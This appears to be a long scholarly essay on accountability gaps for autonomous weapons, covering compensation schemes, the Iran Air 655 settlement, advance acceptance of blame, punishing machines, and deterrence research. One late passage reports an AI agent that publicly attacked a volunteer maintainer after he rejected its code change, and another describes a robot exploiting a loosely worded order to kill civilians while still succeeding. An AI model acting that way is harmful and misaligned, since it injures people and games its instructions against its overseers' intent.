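In a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), Diego Mauri argues that existing law covers states that deliberately misuse autonomous weapons, plan an attack badly, or overlook a malfunction they should have known about. It does not cover what he calls false positives, in which the weapon attacks the wrong target although the authorities did everything they should. The state has then breached no obligation and has no duty to compensate. Crootof takes a similar view, and Mauri quotes her 2022 statement that the gap for civilian harm is "built into the structure of the law of armed conflict".

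Judges could narrow the gap by demanding more care from states. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had violated the right to life by failing to confiscate the gun of a man who then attacked a school, although the authorities had no reason to know of an immediate danger. Mauri doubts that this approach is enough, because it strains the existing law and would not apply to the United States, Israel, China or Russia, which have not accepted the jurisdiction of such bodies.

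He would prefer a new treaty based on the rules for spacecraft. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage it does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was careless. If the object hits another country's satellite in space, the launching state pays only if it was at fault, because both countries were engaged in the same dangerous activity. Like people beneath a satellite, civilians beneath a drone gain nothing from the activity and did not choose the risk.

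Mauri calls his principle "killer pays", after the rule in environmental law that the polluter pays. States would remain responsible for breaches in the ordinary way, and would also owe compensation for false positives. The treaty would set strict standards for testing, and victims could apply directly to a claims commission. That would improve on the space convention, under which only states can claim. Mauri concludes that the responsibility gap does not justify a ban on autonomous weapons, because a treaty could fill it. He leaves open whether human dignity justifies one.

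States have made little practical use of the space convention. After a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, came down in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada claimed and did not expressly accept liability under the convention. Mauri concedes that the countries most likely to field autonomous weapons first may not join the treaty he proposes.

His treaty would also need a way to separate false positives from the incidental deaths that the law of war permits. Families of bus passengers would receive compensation if a drone mistook the bus for a tank, but apparently not if the drone correctly hit a tank and the blast killed people on a passing bus. An army could therefore save money by describing its mistakes as collateral damage. The lawyer Michael Reisman, whom Crootof cites with approval, would avoid this by compensating the families in both cases, whether or not the attack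 was lawful.

### What companies would owe

Saxon would apply the polluter-pays principle to arms manufacturers. The main contractor would pay for damage that its autonomous weapon caused, and could then sue whichever supplier was at fault. His example is the F-35 fighter, which has 300,000 parts from more than 1,400 suppliers, so a bereaved family could hardly work out which part had failed. Saxon considers near-strict liability fair because a company risks only money, whereas a convicted person loses his liberty. Pacholska observed in 2022 that more scholars were coming to support holding arms companies accountable.

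American law was far from this in 2015, when Human Rights Watch examined it. The US government had given up its immunity from many civil claims, but not from claims about policy choices, combat or harm in foreign countries. Most claims over an autonomous weapon would fall under at least one of these exceptions. British courts were somewhat more open, and let the families of soldiers killed in Iraq sue for negligence, but they refused to judge high-level policy or decisions made during combat.

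American contractors shared much of their government's protection from lawsuits. Courts dismissed a claim about a weapon's design if the government had approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company had not concealed a danger it knew about. They also rejected claims arising from combat, including one against the maker of a missile that hit friendly forces near the Kuwaiti-Saudi border. A family could therefore lose its case against the military because choosing the weapon was a matter of government policy, and its case against the company because the government had approved the design.

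The protection for approved designs did not cover products that the military bought off the shelf. That exception could matter for decision-support systems built on commercial software, although the company could still argue that the claim arose from combat.

Even without immunity, Human Rights Watch thought victims would struggle to prove a defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design. When a car's brakes fail, a court can infer that something was wrong with them, but a civilian's death does not show that a weapon malfunctioned, because the law of war allows some incidental deaths. A design defect is a foreseeable and unreasonable danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. To prove one, a victim's family would need expensive experts and a comparable weapon, and the government might declare the technology a state secret.

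Saxon adds that a company could pass the cost of compensation on to its customers. This need not weaken deterrence. If a dangerous drone becomes more expensive than a safe one, the defence ministry has a reason to buy the safe one, provided that another company sells it.

### The downing of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board, including 66 children. The ship had a new combat system called Aegis, which combined radar, computers and missiles. Crootof classes Aegis as an autonomous weapon, but that day it worked more like a decision-support system. The crew was running it in a semi-autonomous mode, and the captain, Will Rogers, ordered the launch.

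Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter, but the official accounts attribute the error to the crew's reading of the data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew misread the computer data and concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says that Aegis detected the airliner's civilian identification signal soon after take-off. An operator had also picked up a military signal from another aircraft on the ground, and wrongly matched it to the airliner. A sailor then checked the flight schedule in a darkened room and reported that no flight was due. He had to allow for a time-zone change, and the flight was late.

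The machine's design may have contributed. Saxon cites a letter from Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and reports that Aegis worked as intended but that its display console did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that senior naval officers had feared for weeks that the inquiry would discredit Aegis. The inquiry found that the crew had made mistakes, but no one was punished publicly. The Pentagon cleared Rogers and his crew, who had been under severe stress. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported Crowe as saying that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed to rule out a threat. A memo in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) even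 instructs the regional commander to withdraw an administrative censure, the mildest penalty.

Within days, the United States offered to compensate the families. Some victims' heirs sued the government and the manufacturer in American courts, which dismissed the claims because the deaths arose from combat. As a result, no court decided whether a better display would have prevented the attack.

Iran had more success suing as a state. It brought its case in May 1989, according to the International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, and the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. The two governments settled in February 1996, more than seven years after the attack, so the case ended without a judgment. The United States never admitted legal fault.

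Saxon's figure of nearly $132 million for the compensation is the total for several disputes. The agreement filed with the International Court of Justice and a 1996 award of the Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal both give the settlement as $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million concerned the airliner. The Spokesman-Review reported that the other $70 million settled Iranian claims about banking. Iran's news agency said that $30 million was for the lost aircraft, but American officials denied this.

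The $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims. It came to $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each of the others. The total matches these rates exactly if 164 of the victims were wage-earners and 84 were not:

164 × $300,000 + 84 × $150,000 = $61.8 million

### Whether payment deters anyone

Rogers paid none of this money, and the Navy may not have paid it either. A legal opinion for the State Department, *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989), concluded that the government could pay Iran Air settlements from the Judgment Fund, a standing fund for legal claims against the United States. The opinion does not show where the 1996 payment came from. If compensation for harm caused by an army comes from such a fund, the army's commanders have no financial reason to be more careful.

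A defence ministry could charge each payment to the budget of the command that launched the weapon. It could also respond to large bills by retraining or dismissing careless officers, so that a sanction on the state would lead to sanctions on individuals. Strict liability would help, because a ministry that has to pay whether or not anyone was at fault saves no money by hiding an officer's carelessness.

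Crootof's case for deterrence is strongest for decisions that governments make in advance, such as which weapons to buy, how thoroughly to test them, and whether to use them near civilians. The prospect of paying another $61.8 million gives a government a reason to buy a better display, even if no captain would think about that cost while under fire from gunboats.

Whether compensation deters an army also depends on the amount. In the drone example, compensation of $250,000 made each launch too expensive. At the $150,000 rate for victims without a wage, the expected compensation falls to $15,000, which is less than the $20,000 the army saves, so it launches. A scheme based on earnings therefore gives armies the least reason to protect children. Crootof quotes the legal scholar John Coffee's remark that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits", and a rich state may decide that it can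 afford the price.

Human Rights Watch objects that no-fault compensation is not accountability, even if governments could be persuaded to offer it. Such schemes, which already exist for people injured by vaccines, help the victims but don't require anyone to accept moral blame or recognise that the victims were wronged. The organisation also doubts that autonomous weapons are useful enough to society to justify a scheme like the ones for vaccines.

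Crootof answers that fault and guilt are different. A war tort would involve public recognition that a state had broken the law, even if no individual deserved to be called a criminal. She also argues that making every negligent soldier a war criminal would weaken the term's condemnation. This answer works well for war torts but not for Mauri's treaty, which would compensate the victims of false positives without finding that anyone had acted wrongly. The families of Flight 655 did not get such a finding either.

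Crootof suggests that the United States might have accepted responsibility for the airliner if Iran had not called the attack a massacre and a criminal act. The early offer of money gives this some support. But Iran's case in The Hague was a claim against a state, with no individual on trial, and the United States still disputed the court's right to hear it.

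## Naming someone in advance, or punishing the machine

When a state compensates a bereaved family, the family gets money and perhaps an apology, but no individual answers for the death. Some philosophers think an army could still provide someone or something to blame. An officer could agree, before any machine goes into battle, to take the blame for whatever it does, or the army could punish the machine itself. These philosophers accept that a sanction needs a culprit, and they try to provide one where Sparrow found none.

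### A blank cheque for blame

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of Sparrow's argument, including his view that it would be unfair to choose an officer after an atrocity and blame her for it. But they think he overlooked that an officer could volunteer beforehand to take the blame.

Under Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, someone of high rank, such as a general or a president, publicly accepts responsibility for everything the army's autonomous robots do, knowing that the robots may break the rules. If they bomb prisoners, she may lose her rank, pay a fine or go to prison, even if her agreement is her only connection to the bombing. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility because everyone knows who is responsible without knowing how much she will have to answer for. In return, she enjoys the prestige of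 her office and gets the credit if the robots do something admirable.

Champagne and Tonkens argue that people can create some relations simply by agreeing to them, as English speakers do when they use the word "chair" for chairs. They therefore reject the assumption that people can be responsible only for what they helped to cause. They point to ships' captains, who accept blame for their officers' conduct as part of the job.

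The signature also gives a general a strong reason to test the robots thoroughly, and to refuse to sign if the results worry her, because she could go to prison for their crimes. If nobody will sign, the army should not deploy the robots. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons, and they suggested asking serving officers whether they would sign, since the answers might be enough to stop development. In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (2023), they extended the proposal to all robots and claimed that it deters better than four rival ways of assigning blame.

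The threat of punishment is a weaker brake if the army can choose whom it asks to sign. Suppose signing is worth 6 to a general, in prestige and promotion, and punishment would be a loss of 40 on the same scale. She will expect to gain by signing if she thinks her chance of punishment is below 6 ÷ 40 = 0.15. If the true chance is 0.2, a general who estimates it correctly will refuse. But if the army asks ten generals whose estimates vary widely, the one who most underestimates the chance may well put it at 0.1 and sign.

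Champagne and Tonkens would avoid this problem by giving the decision to the person at the top of the chain of command, since a country has only one president. But a president may have little to fear from prosecutors who work for her own government.

They also consider the cynical objection that a new volunteer will come forward after each punishment, so the killing will continue. They reply that people learn from disasters, so volunteers should become rarer with each one. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't help the victims of the first disaster.

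### Whether consent makes the punishment fair

Sparrow thought it unfair to punish an officer for decisions she did not control. If she agreed in advance to be held responsible, that largely removes the unfairness to her. A soldier who volunteers for a dangerous mission after an honest briefing cannot say that the army wronged him merely because the danger was real. Similarly, a woman who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if he disappears, even though she never received any of the money.

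However, a guarantee transfers a debt, not guilt. If the friend obtained the loan by fraud, no court should send the guarantor to prison for it, even if she had promised to serve his sentence. A prison sentence condemns a person for doing wrong, and no agreement can make her the one who did it. Champagne and Tonkens say that only those who deserve punishment should receive it. If deploying the robots was reckless, the general deserves blame whether or not she signed. If it was reasonable, she may have given up her right to complain about the sentence by signing, but she still does not deserve it.

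Champagne and Tonkens compare the signer with patients who consent to take part in medical research, but the comparison counts against their argument. Researchers have to explain the known risks, patients can withdraw, and an ethics committee would reject a form on which a patient accepted unlimited harm. The signer accepts an unlimited penalty for acts that nobody can predict, and she cannot withdraw once the robots have attacked.

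The proposal is easier to defend if the penalty is lighter. An officer could fairly agree to explain every wrongful killing to a board of inquiry, to face the victims' families, and to give up her command if the robots commit an atrocity. This arrangement would make her accountable in Bovens's sense without implying that she is a criminal, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted someone who deserves punishment.

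### Whether an officer can refuse

Champagne and Tonkens accept that consent counts only if the signer could have refused. They hold that an officer who is forced to sign is not liable, and that the person who forced her probably is. They also suggest that soldiers who have to operate the robots could formally record their unwillingness and so decline a share of the responsibility.

Yet they also make signing a "nonnegotiable condition" of holding the post. This does not coerce a general or a minister in the ordinary sense, because she can turn down the promotion. But if a captain's colonel hands her the form the night before an attack, refusing may end her career, and some armies might treat it as disobedience.

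The exception for coerced signatures also makes the scheme hard to enforce. After an atrocity, every signer has a reason to say that her superiors pressured her, and pressure such as a hint about her next promotion leaves no record. A court would have to work out who pressured whom, so the signature would not settle who is responsible.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify conditions under which nobody can be accountable for an AI system. One of these is "nominal responsibility", in which a person formally answers for a system but has no real authority over it. A captain who signs for robots that her superiors will launch anyway is in this position. A fair scheme would accept signatures only from people who can cancel the deployment and can refuse to sign without losing their jobs. Few officers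 below the highest ranks can do both.

### Strict liability for commanders

A government could make commanders strictly liable without their consent, punishing them for a robot's war crimes whether or not they were at fault. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, attributes a version of this idea to the philosopher Stephen Kershnar. Kershnar argues that using defensive force does not usually depend on having someone to hold accountable afterwards. A woman about to die of natural causes may still use violence to protect others from an attacker, although she will be dead before anyone can question her. If critics insist that someone be accountable for a robot, Kershnar replies, the law can choose whoever deployed it.

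Cogley objects that this produces someone to punish without showing that she deserves it. The objection is sound if the purpose is retribution. Desert matters less for deterrence, but strict liability also gives a commander a strong reason to hide a robot's crime, because she will go to prison for it even if she took every precaution. If the robot killed prisoners, she may report them as fighters, and the army will then learn nothing about the fault in its robots.

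In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher cites the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita as a warning. After the Second World War, Yamashita was tried for atrocities that Japanese troops had committed in the Philippines. His communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes, but he was convicted and executed. Many people thought this unjust, and later versions of command responsibility were less strict.

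Danaher asks whether the managers of a company that makes non-military robots should answer for its products as commanders answer for their troops. A very strict rule could punish managers who do not deserve it, as in Yamashita's case, while a more relaxed rule could again leave nobody to blame. He also worries that strict rules would delay useful robots, and that loose networks of developers have no one in charge. This last problem is smaller for military robots because an army has a clear hierarchy.

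### The retribution gap and the search for a scapegoat

Danaher traces the retribution gap to a widespread wish to see someone punished, even when nobody deserves it. He cites psychological evidence that people readily see an agent behind events, that they punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they tend to match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender is. As robots cause more harm, people will look for culprits, and in many cases there will be none.

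A strict believer in retribution could reply that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher agrees that nothing has gone wrong by that standard. He worries that when the law punishes no one, people may turn on an innocent programmer, or lose trust in the courts and take revenge themselves. He also thinks the gap could make people more willing to listen to reformers who want less retribution in criminal justice. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) goes further and argues that we should distrust the retributive intuitions that create the gap.

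A general who has accepted responsibility in advance is an obvious target for these feelings. Champagne and Tonkens concede that their proposal works like scapegoating, since it blames someone who may have had no part in the act. They say it is less arbitrary, because the signer agrees and the army chooses her for her rank. That difference is real when she signs, but after an atrocity, a government that already has someone to blame may be less inclined to ask who rushed the tests or bought the cheaper sensor.

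*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because it results from how people design and certify the system, even if nobody planned it.

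Civil aviation comes close to naming someone in advance to take responsibility for whatever happens. An American regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives him final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld this. Elish points out that the rule has stayed the same for decades while computers have taken over much of the flying.

Her example of the result is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane they were used to monitoring. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Its angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. When the pilots correctly lowered the nose, the readings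 became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's reactions, poor training and how the plane presented information, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. Elish explains that regulators considered an autopilot to be working correctly if it gave the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so by that standard only the humans had failed.

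A general who signs for a fleet of robots has more control than those pilots, because she can keep the robots out of battle. Her signature is therefore a better basis for blame than a pilot's presence in the cockpit. But she may have the power to make a lieutenant sign instead. Unless the law forbids this, the person who signs is likely to be the one least able to refuse, who may be the operator nearest the machine.

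### Why Sparrow thought a machine could not be punished

If it is unfair to punish any human being, only the machine is left to punish. Sparrow considered several punishments a court could impose: docking any wages the machine earned, locking it up, sending electric shocks through its damage sensors, or destroying it. He accepted that punishing a machine might satisfy people's desire for revenge.

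But Sparrow thought we could punish a machine only if its suffering moved us as a person's does. He imagined telling a grieving relative that a robot was "suffering" because nobody had oiled its gears or let it play chess online. No relative would accept that. His test is to suppose that the robot turned out to be innocent. If we had really punished it, we would feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

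Armies want robots so that fewer soldiers have to die, but if a machine passed this test, its suffering would matter as much as a soldier's, and sending it into battle instead would be no improvement. Sparrow concluded that a robot fit to be punished would not be a fit replacement for a soldier.

### Cogley's machine guilt

Cogley rejects both parts of this conclusion. He argues that guilt is partly a way of correcting errors, because when others blame us, it makes us reconsider what we did and act differently next time. A robot that works among people will also make mistakes, so he thinks its engineers should build it to learn from human criticism. He calls the state that would let it do this *machine guilt*. This state would consist of a record that the robot did something wrong, a measure of how serious the wrong was, and a mechanism that uses both to change how the robot evaluates similar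 actions in future.

None of these requires pain or consciousness. Cogley thinks a robot with machine guilt could deserve blame within the area its engineers trained it for, because it could do wrong, acknowledge the wrong and tell its critics that it was changing. He accepts that punishment by definition harms the offender, so he uses "punishment\*" for treating a machine in the same way without harming it. For example, an army could destroy a robot in a way that publicly condemned what it had done.

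Cogley replies to Sparrow that the suffering in human punishment is worth accepting only for its good effects, such as teaching the offender and expressing condemnation. It is better if a machine can learn without suffering. Someone who still wants it to feel pain merely wants to hurt it, and Cogley sees no moral value in that desire. A robot that could not suffer would also have little or no moral status, so an army could, with a clear conscience, send it into battle in place of a soldier.

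*Punishing Robots* defends a similar view by considering four functions of punishment. An army can incapacitate a robot by switching it off and rehabilitate it by reprogramming or retraining it. Only retribution is impossible, and the paper gives this little weight because states often forgo retribution for other goals. For instance, the Allies chose not to try Emperor Hirohito, although Yamashita had been executed.

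The paper's account of deterrence is more original. A robot that feels nothing still works towards goals, so the threat of failure can influence it. Suppose that its commander orders it to clear a house of armed opponents, and adds that if it kills anyone unarmed, its mission will count as a failure with a probability of 90%. Even if killing a bystander made it certain to clear the house, its chance of success would then be only

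1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1

It will therefore spare the bystander as long as it has more than a 10% chance of succeeding without killing anyone.

This would be a useful way to control a robot, but it depends on how well someone writes the order. The penalty is the same for one death as for twenty, so after the first death the robot has no further reason for restraint. *Punishing Robots* describes a similar flaw in an order that allows up to three deaths. A robot that has cleared three rooms without killing any civilians could throw grenades into the last room, with three civilians inside, and still succeed. The paper recommends that humans supervise the robot and revise its orders during the mission, and it assigns blame to the people who draft the robot's rules if those rules lead to disproportionate killing.

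Punishing machines is also less necessary than Cogley suggests. If 500 aircraft run the same software and one bombs prisoners, destroying that aircraft does not improve the other 499. Engineers have to change the software in all of them, which they can do without condemning any. Cogley concedes that engineers could build robots that correct themselves, without punishment, as soon as someone tells them they did wrong. He also says that his argument concerns future machines, and that ordinary standards of reasonable risk are enough for present ones.

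### What the Robovie experiment can show

Punishing a machine might still satisfy people. Courts in medieval Europe executed pigs for murder, and Cogley mentions a rooster that was sentenced to death for laying an egg. He also cites more recent evidence from a 2012 experiment with a robot called Robovie, run by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues.

The robot Robovie showed each participant around a room and then judged a game in which they had to find seven objects in a short time. The experimenters made the game easy enough for everyone to find more than seven, but Robovie told each participant that they had found only five. Many became visibly annoyed and argued with it. Afterwards, 65% held the robot at least partly accountable for the mistake. Cogley reports that nobody held a vending machine accountable at all, while most held a human fully accountable.

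The result suggests that many people are willing to blame a talking robot to some degree. It does not show that a robot can deserve blame, or that punishing it would comfort anyone. The result also concerns a wrong score in a game, which is far less serious than a death in the family.

More importantly, the experimenters were controlling Robovie from out of sight, although 71% of the participants believed that it was acting entirely on its own. Many participants therefore held the robot accountable for what its operators had done. Cogley takes the experiment as a sign that punishing a robot could satisfy people's desire for retribution. It is at least as good a reason to worry that they will blame the robot and overlook the people behind it.

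In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a military case based on Sparrow's aircraft. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous system morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. If the public reacts this way to a real atrocity, Danaher's retribution gap may be smaller than he feared, but commanders may also face less pressure to explain themselves. Danaher similarly warned that companies might try to escape blame by designing robots to attract it.

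### Whether retraining a machine deters anyone

Retraining a drone corrects it, making it less likely to repeat a mistake. A sanction has to burden someone, so whether retraining is also a sanction depends on how it burdens the people who use the drone.

In the earlier example, an officer gains 2 by skipping a check and faces a 0.1 chance of a punishment with a severity of 40. The table compares this with what might happen if her army responded to wrongful killings by dealing with the machine. The figures are invented.

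| The army's response | Chance | Severity for the officer | Expected penalty | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It investigates and may punish her | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | Yes |
| It still may punish her, but its inquiries more often blame the machine | 0.04 | 40 | 1.6 | No |
| It only retrains the drone, and she waits a week for its return | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | No |
| It grounds all of her unit's drones for six months | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | Yes |

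The second row shows the main danger of treating the machine as the culprit. If retraining the drone makes an inquiry seem unnecessary, the officer has less reason to be careful, even though retraining does not directly weaken the threat of punishment. She may even benefit, since the army gives her back a better drone.

Grounding the drones can deter her because she needs them. She is more likely to lose them than to be punished personally, because the army only has to show that a drone killed someone wrongfully, not that she was careless. But this works only if careful units seldom lose their drones, since otherwise she gains little by being careful. Grounding deters by making people worse off, much as a fine on a company works by reducing what its owners earn, and the drone's machine guilt, if it has any, does not make her more careful.

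Retraining the machine is worthwhile even if it deters nobody, because it may prevent another death. An army can retrain the machine and still investigate the officer.

### Machines as legal persons

A law that punished machines would probably have to treat them as legal persons, as the law already treats companies. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "sanction incapacity" for the problem that nobody can meaningfully sue, fine or imprison an AI system. Interviewees asserted in eight passages that a machine cannot be punished, without giving a legal reason, but no passage in the academic papers did so. One engineering manager said "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". A computer science professor compared an AI system to a dog that bites someone, where the victim sues the owner.

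The interviewees worked on civilian AI and gave opinions about what is possible, but did not test it. One of them said that punishing a machine is probably inappropriate if nobody can rehabilitate it, but *Punishing Robots* would count retraining as rehabilitation. The comparison with the dog is more helpful because it separates what we do to the animal from whom we hold liable. The owner may have to train the dog or have it put down, and still has to pay the victim.

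Legal personhood for machines would do the most harm if machines were held liable instead of people. A manufacturer could give a robot legal personhood and a small bank account, then tell victims to sue the robot. Personhood need not shield people from liability, since a court can convict both a company and its director. But if a court can already convict the director, convicting the robot adds little except a public statement that something went wrong.

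Nguyen and colleagues describe a civilian incident that shows how easily an artificial culprit can distract from a human one. An AI agent running on software called OpenClaw proposed a change to a widely used programming library. When a volunteer who maintained the library rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its online identity could pass for a person's, and for more than a week nobody could identify its operator. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. If he could have sued the agent, he would have had a defendant at once, but he would still have had to find the operator, the person who could have prevented the attack.

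## Whether the threat of punishment makes soldiers more careful

An army that investigates an officer after a wrongful killing usually hopes that other officers will take more care. The argument about military machines also assumes that the prospect of a sanction helps restrain people who want to win, and that good will does not reliably do so. Researchers have tested these ideas on criminals, governments, rebels and soldiers, but hardly at all on people who use autonomous weapons.

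### Certainty and severity

The best evidence on deterrence concerns ordinary crime. In *Deterrence*, Daniel Nagin reviews this evidence and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He finds five studies of the threat of prison especially convincing.

| Threat | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jail for not paying a court fine | Randomised trial of ways to make people pay | A strong effect, even when the stay in jail would be short |
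| 25 years or more for a third serious felony in California | People with two such convictions, and similar people who had narrowly avoided a second | About 20% fewer arrests among those with two |
| Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | Adults and juveniles in Richmond, and other cities | No apparent effect |
| Adult courts from the age of 18 in Florida | Offending before and after the 18th birthday | No clear effect |
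| Adult courts in the United States generally | Survey of young men before and after they became adults in law | They thought jail more likely, but there was no convincing sign that they offended less |

Many of the people with unpaid fines paid when they faced a short but almost certain stay in jail. Arrests among the Californians fell by only a fifth, even though they faced decades in prison. Nagin infers that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little. The penalty still has to be unpleasant, and the researchers who ran the trial on fines called their result "the miracle of the cells". The National Institute of Justice, an American government research agency, says in a bulletin that even draconian punishment is an ineffective deterrent if criminals see only a slim chance of being caught.

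Nagin's evidence suggests that a higher chance of punishment deters people more than a harsher punishment does. If so, a calculation that simply multiplies chance by severity is wrong to treat the two as interchangeable. This strengthens the case for dismissals and reprimands, which an army can impose more often than a court can convict. It also makes the problem of many hands more serious, because longer sentences are a poor substitute for a higher chance of punishment.

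Nagin thinks the certainty of being caught may matter so much because many of the consequences are informal. Someone who is arrested can lose a job or the respect of friends, whatever the court later decides. An officer under investigation may suffer in the same way, but only if her comrades disapprove of what she did.

Unlike a burglar, who knows that he is committing burglary, an officer who relies on an outdated map does not know that she is about to hit a school, so she cannot weigh the penalty for it. The threat of punishment can influence only her earlier decision about whether to check the map.

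### The International Criminal Court and deliberate killing

In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, Jo and Simmons (2016) looked for evidence of deterrence in actual wars. They studied 101 states with a civil war since 1945 and 264 rebel groups. Using data from media reports, they compared how many civilians each government or group deliberately killed between 1989 and 2011. The court began work in 2002, roughly midway through this period.

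Jo and Simmons estimate that a government that had joined the court would have killed about 53 civilians for every 100 killed by one that had not. One more investigation or similar step by the court's prosecutor each year, over three years, was associated with 43% fewer killings by governments. Each step a state took to strengthen its own laws against international crimes was associated with 39% fewer.

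These effects are large for a court that, as Jo and Simmons acknowledge, poses only a small risk of punishment. They attribute the effects partly to what they call social deterrence, in which donors, voters and campaigners impose their own penalties on governments that break the law. In states that had joined the court, each additional human rights organisation was associated with three to six fewer killings, while in other states additional organisations made almost no difference. The pattern was similar for foreign aid. The court may therefore restrain governments largely by giving other people a clear standard to hold them to.

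Another possibility is that governments join the court when they are already becoming less violent. Jo and Simmons tried to rule this out by controlling for the type of government and the presence of war, and by comparing similar countries. They concede that these methods cannot account for unmeasured differences.

The results for rebels are much weaker. Jo and Simmons first estimated that action by the prosecutor saved about 17 of every 100 civilians whom rebels would otherwise have killed. After another researcher found duplicate entries in their data, they published a correction (Jo and Simmons 2017) that lowered the estimate to about 11, which is only marginally significant. Rebels also seem to have killed about 70% more civilians in states that had joined the court. This is consistent with critics' earlier warning that the threat of prosecution could give fighters a reason not to make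 peace, although the correction does not show why the killings increased.

Jo and Simmons counted only deliberate killings and excluded collateral damage, which is the main limitation for the argument about machines. Their results support the premise for governments that might massacre civilians, but they provide little evidence about the harder case for the law, a commander who launches drones without asking for the test results.

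### Reciprocity between enemies

Jo and Simmons also found that governments and rebels each killed more civilians when the other did. The political scientist James Morrow found that in twentieth-century wars between states, each side's compliance with the law of war also tended to follow the other's, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Compliance was worse on the treatment of civilians, whom individual soldiers can harm without orders, than on chemical weapons, which governments control more closely.

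Fear of retaliation can restrain an army even if nobody is personally at fault, because the enemy responds to the deaths without waiting for a verdict. This restraint could therefore survive a responsibility gap. But it is a poor replacement for punishment. It works only when the enemy can hit back, and an army that fights with robots exposes fewer of its own soldiers to retaliation. Retaliation often harms civilians who had no say in the original attack. A machine's mistake can also look deliberate to the other side and start a cycle of revenge.

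Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard (2004) report in *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, a study for the Red Cross, that fighters constantly cite the enemy's conduct to excuse their own. They drew on a survey of about 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones. They also questioned around a hundred current and former combatants in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo.

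### Orders, comrades and army values

Nearly everyone in these surveys agreed that war should have limits and that soldiers should not attack civilians. They disagreed about specific cases, such as civilians who help the enemy. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded that sincere support for a rule does not ensure that a fighter will follow it. Fighters conform to their group, leave moral judgement to their superiors, and find justifications for what they do. Killing from a distance or through a computer screen makes it easier to ignore the consequences. Violations seemed to result more often from a lack of clear orders to obey the law than from criminal orders.

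This is good evidence that good will is not enough. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard called training, strict orders and effective sanctions the best ways to secure respect for the law. They wanted armies to punish even minor offences, so that small violations would not become normal and lead to worse ones. That advice is plausible, but their surveys recorded what people knew, believed and intended, and did not compare units that punished misconduct with units that did not.

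Fourteen years later, the Red Cross published a second study with a different emphasis, Terry and McQuinn's *The Roots of Restraint in War*. It describes Andrew Bell's research with 409 members of the Australian army and 1,030 members of the Philippine army. The threat of punishment under national and military law strongly influenced these soldiers, particularly officers. Informal norms among comrades and official "army values", such as courage and respect, influenced them even more.

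In one experiment, Australian soldiers had to advise a commander whether to attack an important bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians would probably die. Some learned that the unit's legal officer considered the attack unlawful, some that most of their unit considered it unethical, and some learned both. Officers responded more to these objections than other ranks did, and their support for the attack fell most when the lawyer and the unit both objected. In a related experiment in both armies, objections from half of a soldier's comrades had most of the effect of objections from three-quarters.

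None of these versions mentioned a penalty, so the experiments compare the effects of legal advice and comrades' opinions but do not measure deterrence. The scenarios were also imaginary, and soldiers explaining what influences them in real life may prefer to mention honour rather than fear of a court-martial. The results suggest that punishment is not the only thing that restrains soldiers, or even the main one, but they do not show that armies can do without it.

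Comrades can also protect wrongdoers. The Australian military held 11 formal investigations into hazing and other abuse between 1971 and 2009, and new cases kept appearing. Terry and McQuinn explain that when soldiers are more loyal to their unit than to the army, witnesses are unlikely to come forward. They quote the historian John Keegan, who trusted in honour because there are "no policemen at the place where death is done in combat". But honour can fail for the same reason, because if the only witnesses are the offender's friends, they may think it honourable to stay silent.

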